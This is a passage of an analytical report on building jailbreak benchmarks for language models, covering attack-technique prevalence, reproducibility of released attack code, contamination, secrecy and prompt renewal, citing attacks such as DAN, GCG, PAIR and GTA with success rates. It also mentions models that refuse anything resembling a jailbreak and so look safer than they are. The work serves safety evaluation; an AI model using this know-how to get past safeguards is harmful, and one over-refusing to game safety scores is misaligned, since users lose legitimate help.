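| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning within the conversation | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
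| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Ready-made automatic triggers | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Popularity predicted success poorly. Across the seven families, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.46, which could easily be chance with so few points. The most successful family, data poisoning, was only the fifth most common. Its lead is uncertain, because with 34 successes in 198 dialogues the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 22%. The labels also overlap, so a success may be due to any of the techniques in the dialogue.

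Among dialogues that used a single technique, the most common was presenting the request in a harmless context, such as academic research (51 cases), but among combined attacks the most common technique was role-play (331 cases).

The literature and the evidence on use differ most clearly on automated attacks. GCG appears in 44% of the papers with attacks, but Piet and colleagues left it out of their study of users' jailbreaks because such methods are expensive, require expertise and are less common. The students used automatic triggers in under 4% of their dialogues, partly because the rules left them no time or computing power to run a search, so they could only reuse published triggers. Still, a benchmark that weighted GCG by its share of papers would be a poor model of ordinary misuse.

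The evidence on use has its own bias toward easy attacks. The automatic triggers had the highest success rate in the table, so an attack that few people use can still work well.

### Publicity feeds on itself

JailbreakChat listed the prompts with the most votes near the top, so visitors were likely to see those first, try them and vote on them, which kept them there. Researchers can produce the same effect when they choose a baseline because earlier papers used it and readers expect the comparison.

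A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two equally good attacks have one paper each, and each later paper uses one of them with a probability equal to its share of the papers so far. After ten more papers, all eleven possible splits, from 10–0 to 0–10, are equally likely, so there is a 36% chance that one attack appears in at least nine of the ten purely by luck.

The counting method can add to the bias. An expert checked 13 of the papers from which the audit's language model had extracted attacks, and found that the model had missed nine of the 85 attacks that the papers described in some detail. All nine were lesser-known, and the model missed them even where the same paragraph described a famous attack at the same length.

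One remedy is to treat prevalence as a threshold instead of a weight. If a benchmark requires successful reruns by, say, three unconnected groups, further reruns of a well-known attack don't increase its influence on the score. However, the threshold still excludes a good attack that had bad luck early on and never got three reruns.

### New attacks score zero

An attack published last month has had no time to be rerun in other studies, whatever its quality. Fang and colleagues call the result a growing coverage gap, because new attacks keep appearing after a benchmark has fixed its list. The gap is wider if only peer-reviewed papers count, since review takes time. Dividing the number of reruns by an attack's age is fairer to attacks that are a year or two old, but the newest ones still score zero.

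The jailbreaks in circulation seem to change gradually. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, so most later prompts still resembled the early ones. This suggests that a list based on prevalence remains useful for some months. However, the finding covers only handwritten, general-purpose prompts in 2023, and the jailbreaks the detector missed are the ones such a list would lack.

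Maple and colleagues searched practitioners' lists as well as databases, partly because several important jailbreaks circulated on those lists before any indexed paper described them. They also have a fast track for attacks that suddenly become prominent. The project's security group can admit such an attack if it agrees that there has been substantial coverage in reputable media or incident reports, rapid uptake among practitioners, or explicit interest from benchmarking or standards bodies. The team documents these cases separately from the main literature sample.

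The fast track shortens the delay, but it makes the benchmark more open to publicity bias because all three of its signals are forms of attention. It also still leaves out new attacks that work well but attract little notice. Benchmark builders could instead ask two or three unconnected teams to rerun a promising new attack. This would take more resources, but it would produce the evidence that prevalence is supposed to stand in for and also help older attacks that never became popular.

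### Common attacks and the minimum standard

Developers can see popular jailbreaks too, and they train their models to resist them. Shen and colleagues measured the effect on three versions of GPT-3.5. They compared 55 prompts from the eleven largest groups with 129 from smaller ones, using 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policies restricted. They counted a response as a success if it answered the question.

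| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Prompts from large groups | Prompts from small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

In March the popular prompts were slightly more effective than the others. By November they were less effective, and three of the less popular prompts still worked more than 80% of the time. A benchmark built from the popular prompts would have recorded a larger improvement than one that sampled the smaller groups.

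The model had also learned less than the drop suggests. Without a jailbreak, it answered about as many restricted questions as before. It now refused many known jailbreak prompts even when the attached question was a simple sum, so it seems to have been reacting to the familiar text. Small changes to the wording raised the success rate of the best popular prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

The main reply to this objection is that a benchmark of known attacks tests whether a model meets a minimum standard. An attacker needs no skill to copy a famous prompt, and a developer could have found and fixed any weakness to it. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because it shows only that the model resists those attacks. On this view, the developers' head start is not a flaw, because the test is meant to check whether they have used it. The widely known attacks that MLCommons used in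 v0.5 suit this purpose.

A minimum standard is useful only if some models fail it, and some do. DAN was among the earliest jailbreaks in Shen's collection, and its basic version had stopped spreading by late 2023, possibly because developers had patched it. Two years later, *Guarding the Guardrails* reported that DAN prompts still succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues in the Sapienza exercise. The exercise used a small model, but results for leading models also vary widely in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI rarely copied famous prompts, so its results support testing known mechanisms more than testing known texts.

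The GPT-3.5 results support the same conclusion. A benchmark that uses the exact wording of a popular prompt may show only that the model recognises that wording, and this is more likely if the model was trained on the benchmark. Running several rewordings of each common attack would show whether the developer had fixed the weakness or only blocked the best-known text.

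## Released templates and code

A team needs source material to rerun an attack or test rewordings of it. Some researchers publish only a paper, others add a file of prompts, and a few release everything they used. A benchmark builder who requires released prompts or code can argue that outsiders will be able to check the attack's results and that the benchmark will test the attack the paper described. Whether these claims are true depends on what the researchers released.

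### Levels of release

Suppose a paper reports that an attack worked on 80 of 100 seed prompts. Its creators might release any of the following.

| Released material | What a second team can check |
|---|---|
| Description only | Whether an attack built from the description works at all |
| Fixed attack prompts | Whether the same 100 prompts still work, on the original model or another one |
| Template | Whether the attack also works on other seed prompts |
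| Generating code with settings | Whether newly generated prompts work as well as the originals, and how much the settings matter |
| Full run records, with model version and judge | Whether the creators counted the 80 successes correctly, and where a later run starts to differ |

The 100 fixed prompts may be the best of several attempts at each request, and readers can't check this without the code. Others can apply a template to any request, but some attacks write a new prompt every time and have no template to release. Code is incomplete without its settings, because an attack's configuration can greatly change its success rate.

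The settings should name any other model used to help write the prompts. After running v1.0, Maple and colleagues found that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B, which was among the eight models under test. The overlap may have made that model look weaker than it is. MLCommons keeps records of how it generates each attack, and the team calculated that dropping that attack would not change the model's grade.

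Only run records let others recheck the original result. A second team can apply a different judge to the saved responses without querying the model, which may no longer be available in the same version.

Creators can skip some of these levels, for example by releasing prompts and run records but no code. They can also release different amounts to different people. MLCommons has published only general descriptions of its v1.0 attacks, but it keeps the full records for authorised reviewers. One member organisation has examined the attack implementations.

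### Rerunning, regenerating and reimplementing

Teams that say they have reproduced an attack may have done one of three things.

Rerunning an attack means sending its original prompts again. The text is identical, so if the success rate changes by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the model, how the team ran it, or the judge. A successful rerun shows that those prompts work, but not that the attack would work on other requests.

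Regenerating means using the creators' code to produce new prompts, which tests whether the published ones were typical. The result can change because the code makes random choices, a helper model has been updated, or newer software handles the code differently. Because both teams use the same code, agreement between their results is not fully independent evidence.

Reimplementing means writing new code from the paper. A successful reimplementation is the most independent evidence of the three, since the second team uses the same idea but not the original code. A failed one is hard to interpret because the paper may leave out a necessary step, the second team may have made a mistake, or the original result may have been wrong. A new implementation can also differ so much from the original that it is a different attack under the same name.

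### JailbreakBench and release as a condition of entry

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark built around released artifacts. The paper identified three problems with jailbreak research at the time. Researchers had no agreed way to evaluate jailbreaks. They calculated costs and success rates in ways that others could not compare. And nobody could reproduce many of the results, because the attacks' creators had withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or tested commercial models that kept changing. Public collections such as the JailbreakChat website were unreliable archives because they could go offline.

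Anyone submitting an attack to JailbreakBench had to include its prompts and settings and state what access to the model it required. The organisers suggested including prompts for two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2, to make entries easier to compare. Entrants could not use the benchmark's own judge while developing an attack, in case they learned to fool the judge instead of the model. The organisers could inspect entries by hand and flag those with many attempts wrongly counted as successes.

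For each seed prompt, the archive stores the attack prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict, and the number of queries and tokens used. It also records the attack's settings and overall success rate. The leaderboard adds the date of the test and whether the model ran locally or through a hosting service. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,803 responses in the archive, from five attacks on four models. The judge marked 940 of them as successful jailbreaks.

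JailbreakBench's entry rules did not require the code that generated the prompts. Chao and colleagues chose not to standardise attack implementations because they expected attackers to adapt their methods to each defence. Another team can rerun or rejudge any entry, but may not be able to apply the attack to new seed prompts without the code.

Soon after the team released its artifacts, the success rate of its GCG prompts against OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. The archive is useful here because its saved responses show how the models behaved before the drop, which can no longer be tested by rerunning the prompts. Running the same open model through a hosting service instead of locally made much less difference, changing success rates by at most one to three points.

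### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

When JailbreakBench was released, rebuilding an attack without its code took a skilled person a lot of work. For Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues used AI agents instead. One agent turns the attack's paper into a detailed plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan line by line. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

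The team reproduced 30 attacks this way. The agents could read the creators' code for 22 of them, although they did not run it, and had only the paper for the other eight. The team then tested each new version under conditions as close as possible to the paper's, using the same target model and seed prompts and, where practical, the same judge.

On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This sounds almost perfect, but errors in opposite directions cancel in a mean. The attacks that beat their published rates did so by a combined 92.5 points, and those that fell short did so by a combined 84.8:

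mean deviation = (92.5 − 84.8) ÷ 30 = +0.26 points

The individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Fang and colleagues reported an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. Three of the differences in their table do not match the success rates beside them, and recalculating from those rates gives an average of 5.9 points.

| Result compared with the published rate | Attacks |
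|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 18 |
| Between 5 and 10 points away | 6 |
| More than 10 points above | 4 |
| More than 10 points below | 2 |

Some of this spread is probably chance. If two teams each drew 50 requests at random and the attack's true success rate was 80%, their results would differ by about 6.4 points on average. Using the same requests would reduce the difference but not remove it, because models can answer the same prompt differently. So the typical miss is no reason to doubt the new versions, but a miss of 16 or 20 points deserves an explanation.

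The near-zero mean is also partly due to the procedure. The team gave a new version an extra round of repair when it fell more than 10 points short, but made no similar correction to versions that were too successful. The six attacks that got the extra round had started an average of 16.2 points short. With those six at their starting values, the overall mean would have been about −1.8 points.

A matching success rate doesn't prove that the new code carries out the same attack, so the team compared four of the new versions with the creators' code on eight criteria, such as the main steps, the prompts and the stopping rule. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. One had beaten its published success rate by 13.5 points, so a faithful copy can still have quite a different success rate. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues describe these as targeted checks that don't prove all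 30 are faithful.

### What the original code added

The eight attacks rebuilt from papers alone averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, while the 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above. The typical difference from the published rate, in either direction, was about the same, at 5.2 points without code and 6.2 with it. Missing code therefore seems to have made the rebuilt attacks weaker, but not further from their published rates.

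Even this difference may not be due to the code. The eight attacks had higher published rates, averaging 90% compared with 82% for the others. An attack with a published rate of 90% can gain at most 10 points but can lose many more.

Fang and colleagues ran a better test by rebuilding five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. The code made the attacks considerably stronger but brought the average only slightly closer to the published one, from 10.5 points below it to 9.3 points above it.

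The gain was larger for more complex attacks. Having the code added about five points for a simple template attack, but 48.6 points for GTA, a complex multi-turn attack. According to Fang and colleagues, the code mainly supplied details the papers left out, such as default settings, formatting and retry rules. The average gain of about 20 points is probably too high for attacks in general, because the team chose some of the five attacks for having beaten their published rates by the most.

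### Why MLCommons could not match some published rates

Jailbreak Foundry's results look more encouraging than those of Maple and colleagues, who report that they sometimes could not reproduce published success rates for v1.0. They don't say how many attacks fell short or by how much.

The gap may exist partly because the original papers defined success differently and tested weaker models. The team adds that studies with similar definitions still judge responses in different ways, and that an attack tuned to one model may work poorly on others.

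Other results support the explanations based on weaker models and poor transfer. Chao and colleagues generated GCG prompts on Vicuna, where the prompts worked for 80% of requests. The same prompts worked for 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. Success rates can fall just as much on newer models. Fang and colleagues rebuilt the TAP attack, and their code reached 86% on GPT-4o, the model in their matched test, but 0% on GPT-5.1.

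The two projects' findings are compatible because Fang and colleagues recreated the original conditions as far as they could, while MLCommons tested the attacks on its own models with its own judge. A published success rate describes how an attack performed against a particular model at a particular time, and there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere.

A benchmark team should first run its version of the attack under the original conditions, or as near to them as possible, to check that the implementation works. Then it should test current models. If it skips the check and an attack scores 5% on a new model, it can't tell whether the model has a good defence or the code has a bug.

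### How often released code works

A released repository can still be of little use. Chu and colleagues examined 31 safety benchmark papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Twelve of the benchmarks covered jailbreaks, and the rest covered hallucination or prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. Two researchers independently tried to run each repository's example scripts, with a four-hour limit for setup and debugging. When their results differed, Chu and colleagues used the better result.

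| Outcome | Benchmarks | Share of all 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran only after changes | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| No code to run | 7 | 23% |

The headline figure of 39% counts papers with no code as failures. Of the 24 benchmarks that did release code, half worked without changes and 21 worked in the end. Even these experienced testers needed about two hours on average to get an example to finish. The most common problems were mismatched software versions and scripts that pointed to nonexistent folders.

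Repairing code can also make results harder to compare. A major update to OpenAI's software library broke code written for the older version, and six of the 27 public repositories either could break this way or had mixed the two versions. One tester rewrote the affected code using OpenAI's guide, while the other left most of it unchanged and added a layer to translate between versions. Both repairs worked, but two papers that each used a different one would report results from different code under the same benchmark's name. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether this changed any scores.

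The study also examined whether influential benchmarks have better code. It measured influence mainly by citations per day and code quality by automated checks for errors, complexity and ease of maintenance. None of the quality measures correlated significantly with influence, but the prominence of a paper's best-known author did, at 0.71. Papers with code that ran also had more citations than papers with no accessible code, while papers with code that needed changes had no clear advantage. Researchers seem to care whether code works, but not how well it is written. With only 31 papers, the study could easily have missed a modest link between code quality and influence.

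These results concern benchmark papers, so they do not show how often the code for individual attacks works. Chu and colleagues also collected 382 other papers on the same three topics, about two-thirds of them on jailbreaks. Only 44% of these had an available repository, compared with 87% of the benchmark papers, and the testers did not try to run the code in these repositories. The 382 papers cover defences as well as attacks, but the 44% figure suggests that a strict requirement for code could exclude more than half of the published attacks, regardless of their quality.

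### Should missing code still exclude an attack?

The case for excluding attacks without released code was strongest when reimplementing one took weeks and the result was uncertain. That is no longer true of every attack. Jailbreak Foundry reproduced eight from their papers alone, all within 12 points of their published rates and five within 7.

The eight are not a random sample, however, because Fang and colleagues considered only papers that reported results on one of two standard sets of harmful requests. They also left out attacks that need access to a model's internals, including GCG, the most-mentioned attack in the literature. The quality of a new version also depends on who or what builds it. When the team used a different AI model for planning, the rebuilt GTA succeeded 46% of the time instead of 100%, even though the creators' code was available.

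A weak implementation of an attack harms a benchmark more than leaving the attack out. Readers can see that an attack is missing, but they may mistake a weak implementation's low success rate for evidence that models resist the attack.

Published success rates are an imperfect check on a team's own version of an attack, since they may be too high. The attack's creators may have reported their best configuration or used a lenient judge. If so, a team that keeps repairing its version until it matches the paper will confirm an inflated figure, especially if it makes repairs only when its result is too low.

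Missing code should count against an attack but not automatically exclude it. The paper should give the full text of any template and enough detail about the settings for a second team to reimplement the attack without guessing. The reimplementation should come reasonably close to the published result under the original conditions, or the team should be able to explain why it doesn't. The team should then archive its own code and run records so that the next team doesn't have to start from the paper alone. For complicated attacks like GTA, the paper often won't give enough detail, and it is better to ask the creators for their code before trying to rebuild it.

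The same standard should apply to attacks that have released code. A repository that doesn't run, or runs only after undocumented fixes, offers less assurance than a clear paper and a tested reimplementation.

### Attacks that are hard to package

The easiest attack to release is a template that turns any seed prompt into an attack prompt. Attacks that rely on human skill, long conversations or compute-intensive searches are harder to put in a repository, so a benchmark limited to attacks with released code will tend to leave them out.

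Human skill is the hardest part of a jailbreak attack to release. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, an experienced red-teamer's attacks worked far more often than random combinations of the same techniques. Even if FAR.AI released all 500 of the expert's attacks, it couldn't release the judgement that would help someone design new ones for a new model. Chao and colleagues also note that researchers have largely turned to automation because collecting jailbreak prompts by hand takes so long.

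A saved conversation is hard to replay on another model because the attacker's third message may respond to something in the original model's second reply, and the other model may have replied differently. Code that writes each message as the conversation develops avoids this problem but is harder to build and check. Only five of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry take several turns, and two of those are variants of the same attack. More than half build a prompt once and do not search for a better one. MLCommons v1.0 excludes multi-turn conversations.

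An attack that relies on a long search may have public code but need more compute than most teams have. In JailbreakBench, GCG used 256,000 queries for each seed prompt, while PAIR averaged 34 against Vicuna. A team with little compute may shorten the search or reuse prompts from another model, which may transfer badly. The benchmark then tests a weaker version of the attack it names.

Benchmark developers may also choose seed prompts for convenience. For v1.0, MLCommons reviewers favoured short, direct requests that many attacks could transform consistently. When an attack produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, the team replaced that prompt with one from another attack in the same category. Both choices make a large benchmark practical to run, but they give more weight to attacks that reliably turn simple requests into valid prompts.

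Leaving out attacks that are awkward to run can change which model looks safer. Fang and colleagues compared attacks that try many independent variations of a prompt with attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target's replies. PAIR and GTA, two of the most resource-intensive attacks in the study, are of the second type.

| Model | Independent variations | Revision using the target's replies | Average of the two |
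|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.0% | 71.5% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9% | 26.8% | 39% |

GPT-5.1 looks safer when a benchmark weights both kinds of attack equally, but GPT-4 would look slightly safer if the benchmark dropped the revising attacks because of their cost. Eleven attacks are too few to tell us much about search methods in general, but the comparison shows that the bias will not affect all models equally.

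Accepting attacks without code would not correct the bias, because it would mostly admit more simple templates, which are the easiest attacks to rebuild from a paper. A benchmark could instead test the difficult attacks separately, with stated limits on hours of human work, turns and queries, and archive every conversation. A second team would not get the same conversations, but it could recheck the judging and test whether people with similar experience succeed about as often in the same time.

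## What happens once an attack is public

Publishing a benchmark's attack prompts lets other researchers check its scores, which is why JailbreakBench required entrants to release theirs. It also gives developers prompts to train on and would-be attackers working jailbreaks. The danger of misuse is greatest for open-weight models, because their developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

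Public jailbreak prompts can end up in training without any cheating by developers, because they are useful training material. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a way to teach a model to refuse a disguised request as it would the plain one. The training used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, paired with disguised versions from public collections of PAIR attack prompts. The test used 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format. A good result would show that the training works on new requests, but not whether it works on other kinds of attack.

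Overlap can also be accidental. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained models on a public safety dataset that includes jailbreaks collected from the internet. The dataset already contained some of the benchmark prompts they planned to test with. They removed these by searching for shared strings of text, which can miss reworded copies.

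### Recognising a prompt or resisting the mechanism

A model may refuse a well-known jailbreak because it resists the attack's mechanism or only because it recognises the text, as GPT-3.5 seemed to in Shen's study. Rewording the jailbreak, or putting a harmless request into it, helps to show which explanation is right.

A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak can look safer than it is. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", so they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

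### A test with fresh prompts

Contamination means that a model has trained on a benchmark's public material, which makes its score misleading. To test for it, a team can compare public attack prompts with fresh ones that use the same mechanism. In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 20 of 200 public prompts (10%) and 56 of 200 fresh ones (28%). The difference is 18 points, and its 95% interval is

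18 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200 + 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 200) × 100 = 18 ± 7.5

or about 10 to 26 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the fresh prompts may simply be stronger attacks. The team must first show that the two sets are equally hard for a model that has seen neither.

If the attack succeeds against such a model on 30% of the public prompts and 40% of the fresh ones, 10 of the 18 points may have a cause other than contamination. If these sets also have 200 prompts each, the interval for the remaining 8 points is about −4 to 20, so the evidence for contamination is weak.

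The calculation also treats the result for each prompt as independent. If each set has ten templates with 20 requests each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The interval for the original 18 points then widens to about 5 to 31. Adding templates would narrow the interval more than adding requests to the same ten.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, show how much work a fair comparison takes. They studied TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and wrote new questions by hand to match one of its categories. They accepted the new set only after four checks:

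- Models trained before TruthfulQA's release did about equally well on both sets.
- A trained text classifier could not reliably tell the sets apart.
- People could not reliably pick out the new question from a group of three.
- The questions in the new set were about as similar to one another as those in the old one.

Some of the twenty models then tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The difficulty check was fairly loose, since it used three older models and had margins of error as large as 8 points, but a 16-point gap is hard to attribute to that imprecision.

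The same check would be harder for jailbreaks. A model old enough not to have seen the public prompts may be too weak to follow a complicated attack. Both sets would then fail against it and look equally weak, even if one was much stronger against current models.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot. The best of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The drop could be due to contamination, meaning that the model had trained on the public prompts, or, as Young acknowledges, to differences between the two sets. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research questions, while many of the public ones were openly harmful.

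The public set also evidently included hundreds of harmless conversations. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts across the whole study, so most of its 51.1% score on the public set came from letting harmless text through. Its fall to 24.8% therefore overstates how much worse it became at catching harmful prompts.

A benchmark team can avoid most of these problems by keeping a random part of its prompts private from the start. If it writes 400 prompts and publishes a random half, any difference in difficulty between the halves will be due to chance. Haimes and colleagues suggest doing this and regularly comparing scores on the public and private parts.

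### How long public benchmarks stay useful

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rated 26 language-model benchmarks with a system called BenchRisk, which lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. A benchmark earns points for each precaution it takes. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gains 0.56 points.

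BenchRisk rates benchmarks from 0 to 100 on longevity, one of its five scales. AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28. Twenty scored 11 or less, including six that scored 0.

These scores measure precautions, not how long the benchmarks lasted. Many of the longevity precautions are forms of secrecy, so a fully public benchmark will almost certainly score badly. McGregor and colleagues compared the ratings with the speed of progress on seven benchmarks. Model scores rose most slowly on private ARC-AGI, but McGregor and colleagues consider the sample far too small to support a conclusion. Neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench was among the 26 benchmarks rated.

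BenchRisk also grew out of MLCommons's own work, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they studied first, including AILuminate. The v1.0 paper cites BenchRisk to support withholding prompts, but the two papers are not independent because they share at least four authors.

Secrecy can also become less effective over time, because competitors learn a little about a hidden test from each score, even if they never see the questions. ARC-AGI competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on its private test over four years, and the benchmark's creators now suspect that entries have become overfitted to it.

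### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons divides the v1.0 material between the public and authorised reviewers as follows.

| Part of the benchmark | Public | For authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Taxonomy and general procedure | Names, templates, settings and code |
| Prompts | How the team chose the seeds | Finished attack prompts and the seed behind each one |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rules and error rates | Component models, their instructions and thresholds |
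| Results | Each model's grade and resilience gap; averages by hazard and attack category | Full responses and scoring records for each model |

Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and based it on the worst realistic harm that could follow. They withheld each model's results by hazard because, with only 24 seeds per hazard and a judge that gives yes-or-no answers, they could not calculate margins of error that included the judge's mistakes.

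The policy offers limited protection. MLCommons takes all its attacks from papers and forum posts, which developers may already have trained on. The seeds come from a public set of about 12,000 prompts, though MLCommons plans to switch to a private set. A developer that trained on the public prompts could lower its model's rate of harmful responses when no attack is used. If the attacks still worked as well as before, the resilience gap would widen and the model would look less resilient.

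Keeping prompts secret is also harder with closed models, because testers have to send the prompts to the developer's servers. MLCommons tested only open-weight models in v1.0, partly to control who kept the data.

### What outsiders cannot verify

Without access to the attacks, outsiders can't tell whether an instance is typical of its category, whether the code implements it correctly, or whether it is so well known that every developer has already blocked it. They also can't compare the benchmark's prompts with new ones. Without the models' responses, they can't investigate why three models had negative resilience gaps.

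The judge's secrecy is also a problem because, although MLCommons kept the judge's component models out of the test panel, outsiders can't check whether any of them are closely related to the models tested. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) show how an evaluator can unintentionally favour a model. They trained one copy of a model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude, then had GPT-4o and Claude compare the copies' outputs. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time. The effect may be smaller in a jailbreak benchmark, because deciding whether a response is harmful depends less on taste.

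Authorised review can fill some of these gaps, but MLCommons decides who gets access, and the only review it has reported was by one of its own members. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects more generally that private benchmarks transfer authority to whoever runs them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that developers can still test many versions privately on a secret benchmark and disclose only the best results.

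*TRUCE* (2024) describes a partial remedy. The benchmark's owner gives an auditor a digital commitment to each item, which keeps the item hidden but prevents anyone from changing it. The auditor then has some of the items revealed and checks them. If 60 randomly chosen attack prompts are all sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the set are defective. This would catch broken prompts and later substitutions, but it wouldn't show whether the owner had left out important attacks.

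### Renewing the prompts

A benchmark team can keep replacing its prompts instead of keeping one set secret. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates this. Its single-turn version runs four existing attacks on each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, using four small open models as development models. This produces a large pool of attack prompts, from which the team selects 500.

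The team compared random selection with three rules based on how many development models each prompt had jailbroken. The table shows how the resulting benchmarks performed on ten other models. Two models count as distinguishable if the 95% intervals for their success rates do not overlap.

| Selection rule | Average success rate | Pairs of models told apart | Seed prompts represented |
|---|---|---|---|
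| Choose at random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Take the prompts that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Go through the seeds in turn, taking the best remaining prompt for each | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Take the best prompt for each seed, then fill up with the strongest of the rest | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

Picking the strongest prompts raised the success rate by almost 29 points but made the benchmark worse at telling models apart. When nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the models get similar scores. A team that mainly wants to compare models would do better with random selection or with the rule that takes seeds in turn. The 81.8% covers only prompts the team chose for their success, so it doesn't estimate how often jailbreaks work in general.

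In a wider test with 13 held-out models, the strongest prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time on every model, including OpenAI's o1. On ten of the 13, the success rate was higher than the average for the development models. However, the success rate reported elsewhere in the paper for another evaluation model, Llama3-8B-RR, was only 7.0%.

### Prompts that suit the development models

Selecting prompts this way could favour those that exploit quirks of the development models, which would make the benchmark unfairly hard on closely related models and too easy on others. To check, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama development models and then without the Gemma one. Success rates fell by 1.6 and 0.6 points on two larger or newer Gemma models, and by 0.2 and 1.4 points on two other Llama models. All four drops are consistent with such a bias, but they are too small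 to matter much.

Chang and colleagues found that quirks can be a serious problem when there is only one development model. They compared 150 small models with the same kind of safety training. Among pairs of models from the same pretraining run, 67% shared the same best attack template out of 91. The figure fell to 27% when the pretraining was repeated on the same data with a new random seed.

Groups of strong prompts transferred much better. The top tenth of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from a new run. Choosing hundreds of prompts that break several models, as Zhang and colleagues do, is therefore much safer than looking for a single best attack on one model. The same risk applies to the attack settings that MLCommons chose using three models. However, Chang's models had at most about a billion parameters, and the study counted any reply other than a refusal as a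 success.

A bias against whole mechanisms would be harder to detect. The four development models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and models that size may be unable to decode a complicated cipher. The selection rules would then discard a prompt written in such a cipher as a failure, even if it worked on a much more capable model. Removing one model family at a time can't reveal this bias, because the remaining models are just as small. Including a few larger development models would reduce the risk but cost more.

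### What a renewed set protects against

Zhang and colleagues also built a replacement benchmark with none of the original prompts. It ranked the ten models almost the same way, reversing only 4 of the 45 pairs. A team could therefore replace a contaminated set and keep most of what it knew about which models were safer. Changes in the scores would be harder to interpret, since the new prompts might be stronger or weaker than the old ones.

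The old and new sets can be used for a fresh-prompt test, but they may not be equally strong. If the original set contains the strongest prompts in the pool, a replacement from the same pool has to use weaker ones. Those would succeed less often, which could hide contamination, so the team would need to compare the two sets on a model that had seen neither.

Renewing the prompts also doesn't stop a developer from generating its own with the same public attacks and training on them. If the model then resists new prompts from these attacks, it has learned more than the specific prompts it was trained on, and its score is partly deserved. It may still fail against other attacks, so a renewed benchmark needs new attacks as well as new prompts.

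Renewing the set regularly would also allow a compromise between secrecy and openness. A team could keep the current set private and publish each one after replacing it, leaving out any prompts that are still too dangerous. Outsiders would have to wait to check a score, but they could eventually rerun the attacks and rejudge the responses.

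## Acceptance at peer-reviewed venues

A benchmark that keeps renewing itself needs new attacks, and its builders have to decide which ones to trust. One possible rule is to admit an attack only if its paper has passed peer review. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. Reviewers filter out papers with weak evidence.
2. The filter works on the claim that matters to a benchmark, which is that the attack succeeds as reported.
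3. The attacks that get through are a suitable sample of the target population.

Any one of these could fail while the others hold. For example, reviewers might read carefully but never test an attack, or test every attack but accept only the most unusual ones.

### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, which Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers at random into two groups, and had each group independently review all of the selected papers.

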